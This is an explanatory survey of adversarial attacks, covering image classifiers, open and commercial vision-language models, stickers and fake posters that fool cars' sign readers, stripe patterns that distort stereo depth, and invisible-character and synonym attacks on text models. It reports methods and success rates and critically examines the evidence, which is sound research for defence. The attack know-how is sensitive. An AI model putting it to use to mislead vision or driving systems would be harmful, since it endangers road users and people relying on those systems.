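Undefended classifiers have failed these tests from the start. In 2014, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of handwritten digits when the single-step attack changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. A stronger network misclassified 87.15% of small colour pictures under smaller changes. It gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%, so an operator could not have caught these errors by looking for uncertain answers.

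Attacks on undefended networks soon succeeded close to 100% of the time, so researchers turned to harder goals and smaller changes. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, introduced RisingAttacK, a white-box method that controls which labels a network ranks as most likely, and in what order. For example, it might alter a picture of a dog so that the network's top three labels are "car", "tree" and "table", in that order. The method calculates how each pixel affects each label's score, finds the few combinations of pixel changes that affect the ranking most, and looks for the smallest mixture of them that produces the chosen order.

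The attack was tested on four networks with 1,000 photographs, one for each label in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday pictures. All four networks had classified every photograph correctly before the attack. The table gives results for the larger of two computing budgets. The shift is the largest change to any pixel value in a photograph, averaged over the successful attacks.

| Network | Success, one chosen label | Average largest shift | Success, 20 labels in order | Average largest shift |
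|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 1.6/255 | 83.1% | 7.2/255 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 2.2/255 | 98.1% | 11.9/255 |
| ViT-B | 93.9% | 1.5/255 | 98.6% | 9.2/255 |
| DEiT-B | 97.9% | 1.3/255 | 99.6% | 7.2/255 |

A shift of one or two brightness levels was usually enough to make the classifier give a randomly chosen label. The attack did not beat its predecessor on every measure. With a single target label on ViT-B, the older method succeeded on 99.98% of pictures, though it made larger changes.

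The experiments tested four freely downloadable networks from about 2016 to 2021, none of them a commercial product, and the attack had full access to their parameters. These tests don't establish the broader claim by the researchers' university, NC State (2025), that the technique could manipulate "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems". The results show that the newer transformer design of ViT-B and DEiT-B offers no real protection by itself.

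### Open vision-language models

Much image recognition now happens inside vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, a connecting module converts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker can still compute gradients of the text loss through the whole chain.

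Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked each model 500 questions about photographs, then repeated the questions after altering the photographs with an untargeted PGD attack. The relative drops below are calculated from the models' accuracies.

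| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Drop in points (relative) | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy | Drop in points (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | | 42.8% | |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 (8%) | 36.2% | 6.6 (15%) |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 (10%) | 33.0% | 9.8 (23%) |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 (12%) | 36.2% | 6.6 (15%) |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 (23%) | 37.4% | 5.4 (13%) |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 (41%) | 31.4% | 10.2 (25%) |

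Llama's accuracy without an attack was 41.6% in the last row because the researchers had to repeat that run with a new sample of questions. Its largest drop, 10.4 points, came at 4/255.

The evidence that Llama is more robust than LLaVA is weak. Fox and colleagues draw that conclusion because Llama's accuracy fell less at high budgets, but at small budgets, where a person might not notice the changes, Llama lost a larger share of its correct answers than LLaVA did. Llama also started from 42.8%, far below the 75.2% that Meta reports for the same test, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own setup caused most of the difference.

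The attack was probably weak. Llama's accuracy was higher at 128/255 than at 8/255, but a good attack would do at least as much damage with the larger budget, which allows every change the smaller one does. LLaVA still answered half of the questions correctly at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the picture with any other. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, helped by scoring that accepted partial matches with any of several human answers. With 500 questions, sampling error alone is 3 to 4 points. The drops of 7 to 10 points at small budgets are best read as a lower bound on how much accuracy these models can lose.

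An attack that needs less computation did far more damage to other open models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked only the image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models they tested. Their untargeted version pushes the picture's embedding as far as possible from the original, and the targeted version pulls it towards the embedding of a different picture. On one model, attacking the encoder took about 100 seconds per picture, while an attack through both the encoder and the language model had not succeeded after 20 minutes. This difficulty may also help explain the modest drops in the tests of LLaVA and Llama, which also attacked through both parts.

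Zini and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 photographs. They then asked the model to describe each photograph in one sentence and used a small language model to judge whether the description's meaning had changed. The results are for an attack budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

| Model | Description no longer matches the original | Description matches the attacker's chosen picture |
|---|---|---|
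| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

It was easy to make a model give a wrong answer, but much harder to choose which one. Even at four times the budget, the targeted attack worked on only 1.6% of pictures for Phi-3.5-Vision. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because one-sentence descriptions of the same photograph can easily differ, and a judge that tends to call two sentences different would raise the first column and lower the second. All four models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

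### Commercial models in 2026

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' parameters secret, so outsiders have to use transfer attacks. Early attempts were moderately successful. Fox and colleagues recount a 2023 test by Dong and colleagues in which altered pictures misled Google's Bard 22% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that simple transfer is still less effective against commercial models than against open ones.

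The most extensive recent measurements come from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Their targeted attack alters a source picture until several freely available image models represent it much as they represent an unrelated target picture, both as a whole and in its individual regions. A change that works on several models at once is more likely to rely on something that other models share. The attack also varies the picture's brightness and colour balance so that the result doesn't depend on one exact rendering.

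The researchers then sent the altered picture to the commercial model, whose internals they could not access, and asked for a short description. GPT-4o rated how similar this was to the commercial model's description of the target picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a successful attack. In August 2026 they tested five recent models on 1,000 pairs of pictures each, with pixel changes limited to 16/255.

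| Model | Success of the new attack | Success of the better of two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |

Newer models were not consistently safer. On the same pairs, the new attack succeeded 82.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 69.6% against GPT-5.5, and the later versions of both resisted it better. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 77.6%. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which altered pictures and their captions together, also found the small GPT-5 models more resistant than their GPT-4.1 counterparts.

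The choice of attack mattered far more than the choice of model. Against six slightly older commercial models, the weakest method that Jia and colleagues tried succeeded 0.1% of the time on average, while their own succeeded 75.0% of the time. Testing with only the weakest method would have made all six models look safe. The 0.1% figure also shows that GPT-4o, which acted as the judge, rarely found a match between unrelated pictures by chance.

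These rates do not measure lost accuracy on a real task, because the researchers asked for a general description, and a model that describes a picture wrongly might still answer a specific question about it correctly. A description that mixed both subjects might also reach a score of 0.5. The budget of 16/255 is twice the limit that Paniagua and colleagues use for changes too small to see, so an attentive viewer may notice that some pictures were altered. However, the attack had to make the model report something chosen in advance, and the results of Zini and colleagues suggest that merely causing an error would be easier.

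### Who controls the pixels

The common objection that real attackers rarely know the model is now a much weaker argument against this research, though critics also object that attackers rarely control every pixel. Jia and colleagues knew nothing about the internals of the commercial models they attacked and still succeeded more often than not. Zini and colleagues point out that products built on open models are also exposed to white-box attacks. They did not test this on a deployed product, and such attacks would probably work less well where the developer had retrained the encoder.

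Control over the pixels is a stricter condition, because the attacker has to deliver a digital file that reaches the model more or less intact. Many services shrink or recompress uploaded pictures, which disturbs the attacker's pattern, but the attacks often still work. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues, with 100 pairs for each of the six older commercial models, JPEG compression reduced the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. Smoothing each pixel with its neighbours reduced it to 60.5%.

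Attackers can most easily choose the exact file a system receives when the service accepts uploads from strangers. Content moderation is the clearest case, and a marketplace that checks sellers' photographs automatically is similar. An assistant that looks at pictures on web pages also fits this description, because whoever runs the page chooses the file. In these settings, the attacker can often prepare many versions of a picture and keep the one that works.

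Attackers are less likely to control the exact pixels in the uses that researchers cite most often. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists biometric verification, medical image analysis and the perception systems of autonomous vehicles as areas where robustness is essential. An identity check that accepts an uploaded photograph gives the attacker full control over the pixels, but one that takes a live picture with its own camera does not. Medical scans normally pass from the scanner to the hospital's own systems, so an outsider would first have to break into those systems, and someone with that access could swap the scan or edit the report instead. A car's camera also takes its own pictures, so an attacker by the road can change only the scene in front of it, and any pattern they add must still work despite the effects of printing, distance,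 viewing angle and changing light.

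## Printed patterns, stickers and road signs

A perturbation computed for one digital image often fails once someone prints the image and photographs the print. The printer shifts the colours, the camera adds noise, and any change in distance or angle alters how the printed dots blend into pixels.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of this problem by including such changes in the search. Their method, called expectation over transformation, treats the picture that reaches the classifier as t(x′), where x′ is the altered object and t is a random combination of angle, distance, lighting and noise. The attacker decides which range of combinations the pattern must survive, then looks for the x′ that maximises

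E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here y is the wrong label the attacker wants, E is the average over the chosen range of views, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original x, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. Because it is impossible to average over every possible view, the program draws a batch of random views at each step (40 for solid objects), computes the gradient for each, and uses the average gradient to change the pattern. Changes that help the attack from most views build up over many steps, while a change that helps from the front but hurts from the side largely cancels out.

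In simulation, the classifier gave pictures altered this way the label the attacker chose in 96.4% of random views. It did the same in 83.4% of views of solid objects, which were redrawn in three dimensions for each view. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, allowing for the printer's colour errors, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier, whose internals they knew, labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and was right in 10. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

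Athalye and colleagues found that an object generally has to be changed more for the attack to work across a wider range of views. An attack on a road sign has to work when the car is far away and close up, in bright sun and under cloud, so attackers usually use visible stickers or whole posters. The perturbation budget then limits the area a sticker may cover, or how odd the sign may look to a passer-by.

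To make the change hard to notice, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined it to a narrow ring around the edge of the sign, which leaves the number or symbol readable. They printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The prints fooled their target classifier 78.3% of the time and three other classifiers 43.3% to 51.7% of the time. All four had read the unaltered prints correctly.

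These rates probably overstate how well the attack works. The team printed the examples that had transferred best in digital tests, and cropped each photograph to the sign before classifying it. They did not test the attack on a car, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene, from tens of metres away. Success also fell as the phone moved back, though Ji and colleagues think the small size of the prints may be partly responsible.

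### Three published attacks on four commercial cars

Car makers keep their sign-reading models secret, so an attacker has to design the pattern on a substitute model and hope it also fools the one in the car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of how well this works on commercially available cars.

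Wang and colleagues looked at hiding attacks, which put stickers on a real sign so that the car fails to detect it. Three published hiding attacks had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. With the same surrogate models and distances as in the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). The rebuilt attacks were therefore not obviously weaker than the originals.

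The team made each attack for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, using two common object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates. The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models. One detected only stop signs, two detected only speed limits and one detected both, giving five pairings of car and sign. Testing three attacks and two surrogates on each pairing gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, starting too far away for the car to detect an ordinary sign.

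The tests measured system-level success, meaning a change in what the whole product does. The cars displayed a speed limit only as they passed the sign, and a stop sign before they reached it. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. Unaltered signs appeared correctly in all 15 control runs, so the stickers were probably the cause when the display failed to show a sign.

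| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Worked with YOLOv5 as surrogate | Worked with Faster R-CNN as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 pairings | 1 of 5 pairings |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 pairings | 0 of 5 pairings |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 pairings | 0 of 5 pairings |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs, and both involved stop signs and the same car, the only one that could recognize both types of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

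The published success rates did not predict which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest rate but fooled a car, while FTE had by far the highest and fooled none, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle. No individual car matched the 6.67% average. In the stop-sign tests, two of the six stickers fooled one car every time, but none fooled the other car.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one test out of eight. But it would give mixed results in three tests out of four, and none of the 30 combinations did, so attacks with intermediate success rates were probably rare. The small number of combinations is a bigger problem. Two successes out of 30 are compatible with an underlying rate from about 1% to 22%, and even that range is too narrow, because the team used the same attack patterns on several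 cars.

Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed completely. Keeping the light constant meant that every result came from bright sunshine, so it is unknown how the stickers would have performed in rain or at dusk. The attacks were also between two and six years old when the study appeared, and a newer one might do better.

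Outsiders can't easily check the results, because the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which cars they tested. They list five possible models, one of them a decoy. An owner of one of these cars can't tell whether it is the vulnerable one, and no other team can find out whether an update has fixed it. The researchers estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they did not test, and treats a single model as representative of each of the others.

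### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Part of the explanation may be that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars remembered the sign in every trial. They displayed a speed limit when they passed the place where the sign had stood, and displayed a stop sign until they reached that place. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. The researchers call the longer memory spatial memorization, because the car keeps the sign until it passes the sign's location, however long that takes.

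This changes what an attacker has to achieve. Divide the car's approach into m short windows, each just long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it, and let pⱼ be the probability that the attack works in window j. To hide a real sign, the attack must work in every window, since a single detection puts the sign into memory. If the windows are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(hidden) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

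To fake a sign that isn't there, the attacker needs only one window in which the car falls for it. The probability of failing in all of them is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ), so

P(faked) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ).

Suppose an attack works with probability 0.9 in each of ten independent windows. Hiding must work in all ten, so it succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Faking needs to work in only one, so it is nearly certain to succeed, with probability 1 − 0.1¹⁰. A tester who averages over video frames, as most earlier papers did, would call both attacks 90% effective. If the attack works with probability 0.5 in each of only five windows, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

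The windows are probably not independent. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so an attack that works in one window will probably work in the next. If an attack always worked in either every window or none, hiding and faking would each succeed with probability p. In the example, the probability of hiding the sign therefore probably lies between 35% and 90%. The two attacks that worked on a real car also suggest some dependence, or else a p very close to 1. If each run had only a 35% chance, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time.

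The formula also depends heavily on the number of windows, m = d ÷ (v × t), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. Wang and colleagues know only that t is at most one second, the shortest time for which they showed a sign. For a car covering 30 metres at 25 mph, t = 1 second gives fewer than three windows, and an attack with p = 0.9 hides the sign 75% of the time. If t is a twentieth of a second, roughly one camera frame, there are 54 windows and the probability of hiding the sign is 0.3%. The researchers therefore average over values of t between those two and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

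By the same formula, the slow test speed may have helped the cars detect the sign. The team drove at the structure's speed limit of 5 mph for safety. At that speed, 30 metres takes more than 13 seconds, and with t = 1 second the probability of hiding the sign falls from 75% to 24%. The same stickers might therefore work better on an ordinary road than they did on the roof.

Wang and colleagues then used the formula to reassess the three attacks. They printed each one for a stop sign and measured how often it fooled the model it was made for, in six distance bands up to 30 metres.

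| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2's results at different distances show where the difference comes from. It hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would have had many chances to store it. Against six other models, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% per frame and 12.6% with memory, which is much closer to the 6.67% measured on real cars.

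Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car fooled by two of them had it. The scoring may have had a similar effect on the car without memory, because an attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign before passing it. The manufacturers' models may also be too different from the surrogates for the attacks to transfer. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and say they don't know why the vulnerable car was so much easier to fool than academic models.

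### Fake and misread signs

If the reasoning about memory is right, faking a sign should be much easier than hiding one. Wang and colleagues compared the hiding and faking versions of SIB. Per frame, the hiding version was about three times as successful as the faking version against the model they were made for. But with memory taken into account, faking succeeded an estimated 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. Against other models, the estimates were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding.

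*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two commercial cars could be made to detect traffic signs that weren't there. Two of the researchers had also worked on the hiding study. The team used an image generator to produce pictures, such as a painted ghost, that a detector takes for a traffic sign. Only 21% of people surveyed saw a real sign in the pictures. The team printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and drove past ten times in each set-up, clearing the car's memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign that did not exist.

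This differs sharply from 6.67% and fits the prediction, but it isn't a clean test because the attack was newer and the signs were different. A better test would use the same method to hide and fake the same sign, and try both on the same cars. The drives took place on one sunny afternoon, so the evidence about poor light is indirect. In video from a separate camera, a fake stop sign fooled an open model in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that a car that keeps detected signs in memory would still display the fake sign every time at night, because a brief detection is enough, but they did not test this on a car.

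A false sign detection matters more when the car obeys signs itself than when it only shows the driver an icon. Ma and colleagues ran ten simulated drives in which the car reacted automatically to what it detected. Their fake stop sign made the car stop every time, while earlier attacks never did. The car recognised SIB's poster only at short range, too late to affect its decision. The memory formula does not account for this timing, because it counts any detection before the sign as a success, even one that comes too late for the car to brake.

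Cars sometimes misread images that nobody optimised to fool them. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt. It also describes an experiment in which a stop sign shown for a split second in a digital billboard advert made a Tesla stop in the middle of the road. An attacker could also put up a convincing copy of a real sign, though people are more likely to notice and remove it than a disguised poster.

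Attackers can also try to make a car read one real sign as another. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman tried this with speed-limit signs in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They generated about 1,500 altered signs using classifiers they had trained, showed the signs on a television screen, and photographed the screen from various distances and angles. A different classifier then read the photographs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert.

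The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in different lighting over several hours. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign reader, and they did so on almost every lap. Each sign tended to work either reliably or not at all, as in the later study of hiding attacks.

The 40% rate applies only to signs that had survived two rounds of selection, so it doesn't measure how often an arbitrary altered sign would work. It is still realistic for a patient attacker, who can select in the same way and needs only one sign that works. Wang and colleagues describe no such selection, which may explain some of the gap between 40% and 6.67%.

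The two studies also define success in conflicting ways. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a failure if the car didn't react to it, but that is the result an attacker wants from a hiding attack. They counted it as a success when the sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute. Counting missed signs as successes too could only have raised their success rate. The experiment involved one car, which is now at least seven years old. It shows that a commercial system of that time could fail repeatedly at normal driving speeds, but not how common the weakness was.

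### Driving models in the laboratory

Tests on bare models show much larger losses. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier attacks. Shadows cast on road signs cut a sign classifier's accuracy to 1.77%, a patch made to look like dirt on the road cut a lane-centring model's accuracy to 2.50%, and a camouflage pattern on a car's bodywork cut a vehicle detector's accuracy to 2.52%.

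The researchers tried the same types of attack on other conventional networks and on six open vision-language models, which they had trained further on driving pictures. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points. For the vision-language models, the drops are calculated from the published accuracies of the versions trained for a single task.

| Task | Attack | Drop, conventional networks | Drop, vision-language models | Average of the six |
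|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading signs | Shadows | 39.1 and 73.1 | 8.6 to 15.8 | 12.7 |
| Choosing a steering direction | Dirty road patch | 40.4 | 0.3 to 14.3 | 7.8 |
| Detecting vehicles | Camouflage paint | about 33 to 35 | 0.1 to 7.1 | 5.4 |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of under 8% for the vision-language models. This holds for lanes and vehicles, but not for signs.

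They conclude that vision-language models are inherently more robust. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because they describe no attack rebuilt to target those models. A shadow chosen to fool a small sign classifier may have little effect on a very different network simply because it wasn't designed for that network. Attacks built for small vision-language models, described in the previous section, almost always made them describe a picture wrongly. Those attacks were digital and targeted other models, so they don't prove the same would happen in driving, but they are a good reason to expect larger losses once an attacker adapts.

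Replacing a car's existing networks would also be difficult. One of the six models needed 851 milliseconds per picture on a server-grade chip, while driving systems typically aim for less than 100. A newer one took 80 milliseconds, but the computers in cars are much less powerful than that chip.

These accuracy figures are based on single pictures, many of them from a driving simulator, so they do not measure the share of signs a car would miss.

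### Stripes that distort distance

Some patterns disrupt driving systems without imitating or hiding anything. Many robots and some vehicles judge distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. If the cameras are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object whose position shifts by s pixels is at a distance of

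Z = f × B ÷ s.

The software finds the shift s by taking a small piece of the left picture and looking for the best match along the same line of the right one. Repeating patterns make this harder because they match in several places. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a spacing of 0.3 metres between cameras as common in autonomous driving. With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 10 metres ahead shifts by 30 pixels. If its rear has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match about as well as the correct one. A shift of 20 pixels would put the car 15 metres away, and a shift of 40 would put it 7.5 metres away.

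*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) reports that researchers at the university and two Japanese universities found that such patterns could trick every type of system they tested, including several sensors, traditional matching algorithms and AI models. In one driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

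Because the ambiguity is in the scene itself, an attacker who uses such a pattern doesn't need to know anything about a particular network, and the pattern is likely to affect many products. But *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a small patch with a plain repeated pattern barely changed the result, with an estimate of 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. The attack became much stronger when the researchers left regular gaps between the repeated elements, and it then misled Intel's RealSense, a commercial depth camera, as well. The Florida team also found that a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covered a whole object with an optimised texture. Driving software that relied on the resulting distances missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

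The Florida announcement gives no error sizes or success rates, and the vehicle tests took place at the university's controlled facility. It shows that the effect can influence a vehicle's automatic responses, but how often this would happen on a road is unknown. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same error without an attacker. A driver can ignore a wrong speed limit on the dashboard, but if the car brakes hard because it has misjudged a distance, the driver behind may have no time to react.

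## Text classifiers and translators under character and word edits

An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but every edit to a text adds, removes or replaces at least one whole character. The attacker can still use a gradient to find which way to move a word's numerical representation to raise the loss, but must then find a real word in roughly that direction, and that word may mean something else. Many text attacks therefore try out candidate edits and keep the ones that help the attack.

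Text models also have a weak point before the network itself. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each. One common way to build the vocabulary is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large collection of text. A common word usually becomes a single token, whose numbers training has adjusted over many sentences. A misspelled word has no token of its own, so the tokeniser splits it into shorter tokens.

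In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) added two invisible characters to the sentence "And I think about my father", one of them a zero-width character between the "t" and "h" of "father". A reader still sees "father", but the tokeniser splits the word into "fat" and "her" because its six letters are no longer consecutive. A Facebook translation model translated the sentence into French as a worry about "my body fat".

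In this case the fragments were familiar words with the wrong meaning. In other cases, such as "netw0rk", the fragments rarely occur in the training text. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automatic fact-checkers, notes that characters missing from a model's vocabulary turn a word into either the wrong pieces or a generic "unknown" token. Its attack searched for the places where such characters would do the most damage. These were often the names and main verbs in a piece of evidence, which matter most for checking a claim.

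### Word substitution as a search

Other attacks replace whole words instead of changing their spelling. The best known is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* This black-box attack needs only the model's labels and confidence scores.

TextFooler first ranks the words by influence. Let F(X) be the score the model gives the correct label for a text X, and let X∖w be the same text without the word w. The influence of w is

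I(w) = F(X) − F(X∖w).

If removing the word "contrived" from a bad review lowers a classifier's "negative" score from 0.95 to 0.60, the word's influence is 0.35. If removing a word changes the label, its influence also includes the rise in the new label's score. TextFooler skips words like "the" because replacing them would break the grammar.

TextFooler then takes the most influential word and collects near-synonyms for it, discarding those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score. If any remaining candidate flips the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score and goes on to the next word. In one film review, it replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully",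 and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive.

Jin and colleagues attacked several classifiers on 1,000 texts per task. The strongest classifier was BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before and that developers could train further for specific tasks.

| Task | BERT's accuracy before | After | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
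| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Real or fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

The attack's success depended on choosing the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the single-sentence film reviews and 80.8% of the news items correctly. Spam filters and image networks also lose less accuracy to random changes than to guided ones.

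Real attackers would face some obstacles that the table doesn't show. The search sent BERT an average of 60 versions of each short sentence pair and 4,403 of each full news article, and a service could notice or block that many queries. On long texts, edits made to fool BERT transferred poorly to other models. Two older classifiers still got 84% to 85% of the edited full-length reviews right. In the fake-news task, making a real article look fake to the classifier was easy, but making a fake one look real was much harder, and that is what a publisher of fake news would want to do.

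These results are from 2019 and don't show how accurate a current classifier would be under the same attack. They also depend on the assumption that TextFooler's word substitutions preserve the text's meaning, which other researchers soon disputed.

### Whether the edited text still means the same

According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), researchers usually limit text attacks by restricting the kind of edit, for example to synonyms, and by capping some measure of distance between the original and altered text. Neither limit guarantees that an edit preserves the meaning.

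Jin and colleagues asked people to check some of their examples. The judges gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of sentence pairs. On average, they rated the similarity between altered and original sentences at 0.91 out of 1 for the film reviews and 0.86 for the sentence pairs.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed 4 as the lowest acceptable average. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an older synonym attack, which evolves its edits over many rounds, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than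 in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the older attack's. Judges who saw a mixture of real and altered film reviews identified them correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some substitutions reversed the meaning of the text. One review called a film "riveting" and a "surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed these to "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. A person might well have changed the label too, in which case this isn't an adversarial example.

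Morris and colleagues then reran TextFooler's search with a grammar checker and much stricter similarity limits, which they had set using human ratings. The average rating for preserved meaning rose to around 4, and the attack succeeded far less often.

| Task | Success with the original checks | Success with stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% |
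| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| The same, with more varied texts (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The original attack cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on the single sentences, 13.6% on the full-length reviews and 6.6% on the Yelp reviews. Under the stricter attack, its accuracy would be about 77%, 78% and 92%, assuming it started from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues measured. Most of the reported drop therefore depended on edits that failed the stricter checks.

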